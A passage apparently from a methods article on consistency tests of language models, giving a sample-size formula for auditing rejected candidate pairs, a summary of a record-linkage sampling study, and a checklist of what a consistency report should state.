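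n = z²p(1 − p)N / (z²p(1 − p) + w²(N − 1))

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2,000 rejected candidates with an expected 9% valid, a margin of 3 points requires 298 readings.

Lam and colleagues tested the design on about 478,000 candidate pairs whose true status they knew. When they cut the share reviewed from about 23% to 7%, the error in the overall match rate roughly doubled. Errors within bands grew most in the middle bands, where matches and non-matches mix. Their design sets the tightest margins in the top bands, which suits someone removing duplicate records. A tester looking for missed links should put more effort into the middle bands.

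Even this sample cannot correct for wordings that never entered the pool.

### What a consistency report should state

Fiedler ends with a reporting checklist for evaluations that use language-model judges. A similar list for consistency tests would include:

- The relation claimed for each type of pair, and the prompts that the rate is supposed to represent.
- How the tester found or wrote the pairs, which filters they had to pass, and how many candidates each filter rejected.
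- How many failures, passes and rejected candidates people audited, how many were valid in each group, and whether the auditors could see the answers.
- The measured rate, the corrected rate and the method of correction.
- A confidence interval, the unit of resampling, and the sources of uncertainty it includes.
- The number of answers per prompt, and how often repeated runs of the same prompt disagree.
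- For each model in a comparison, its failure rate on the pairs found to be false links, and an interval for the difference between models.
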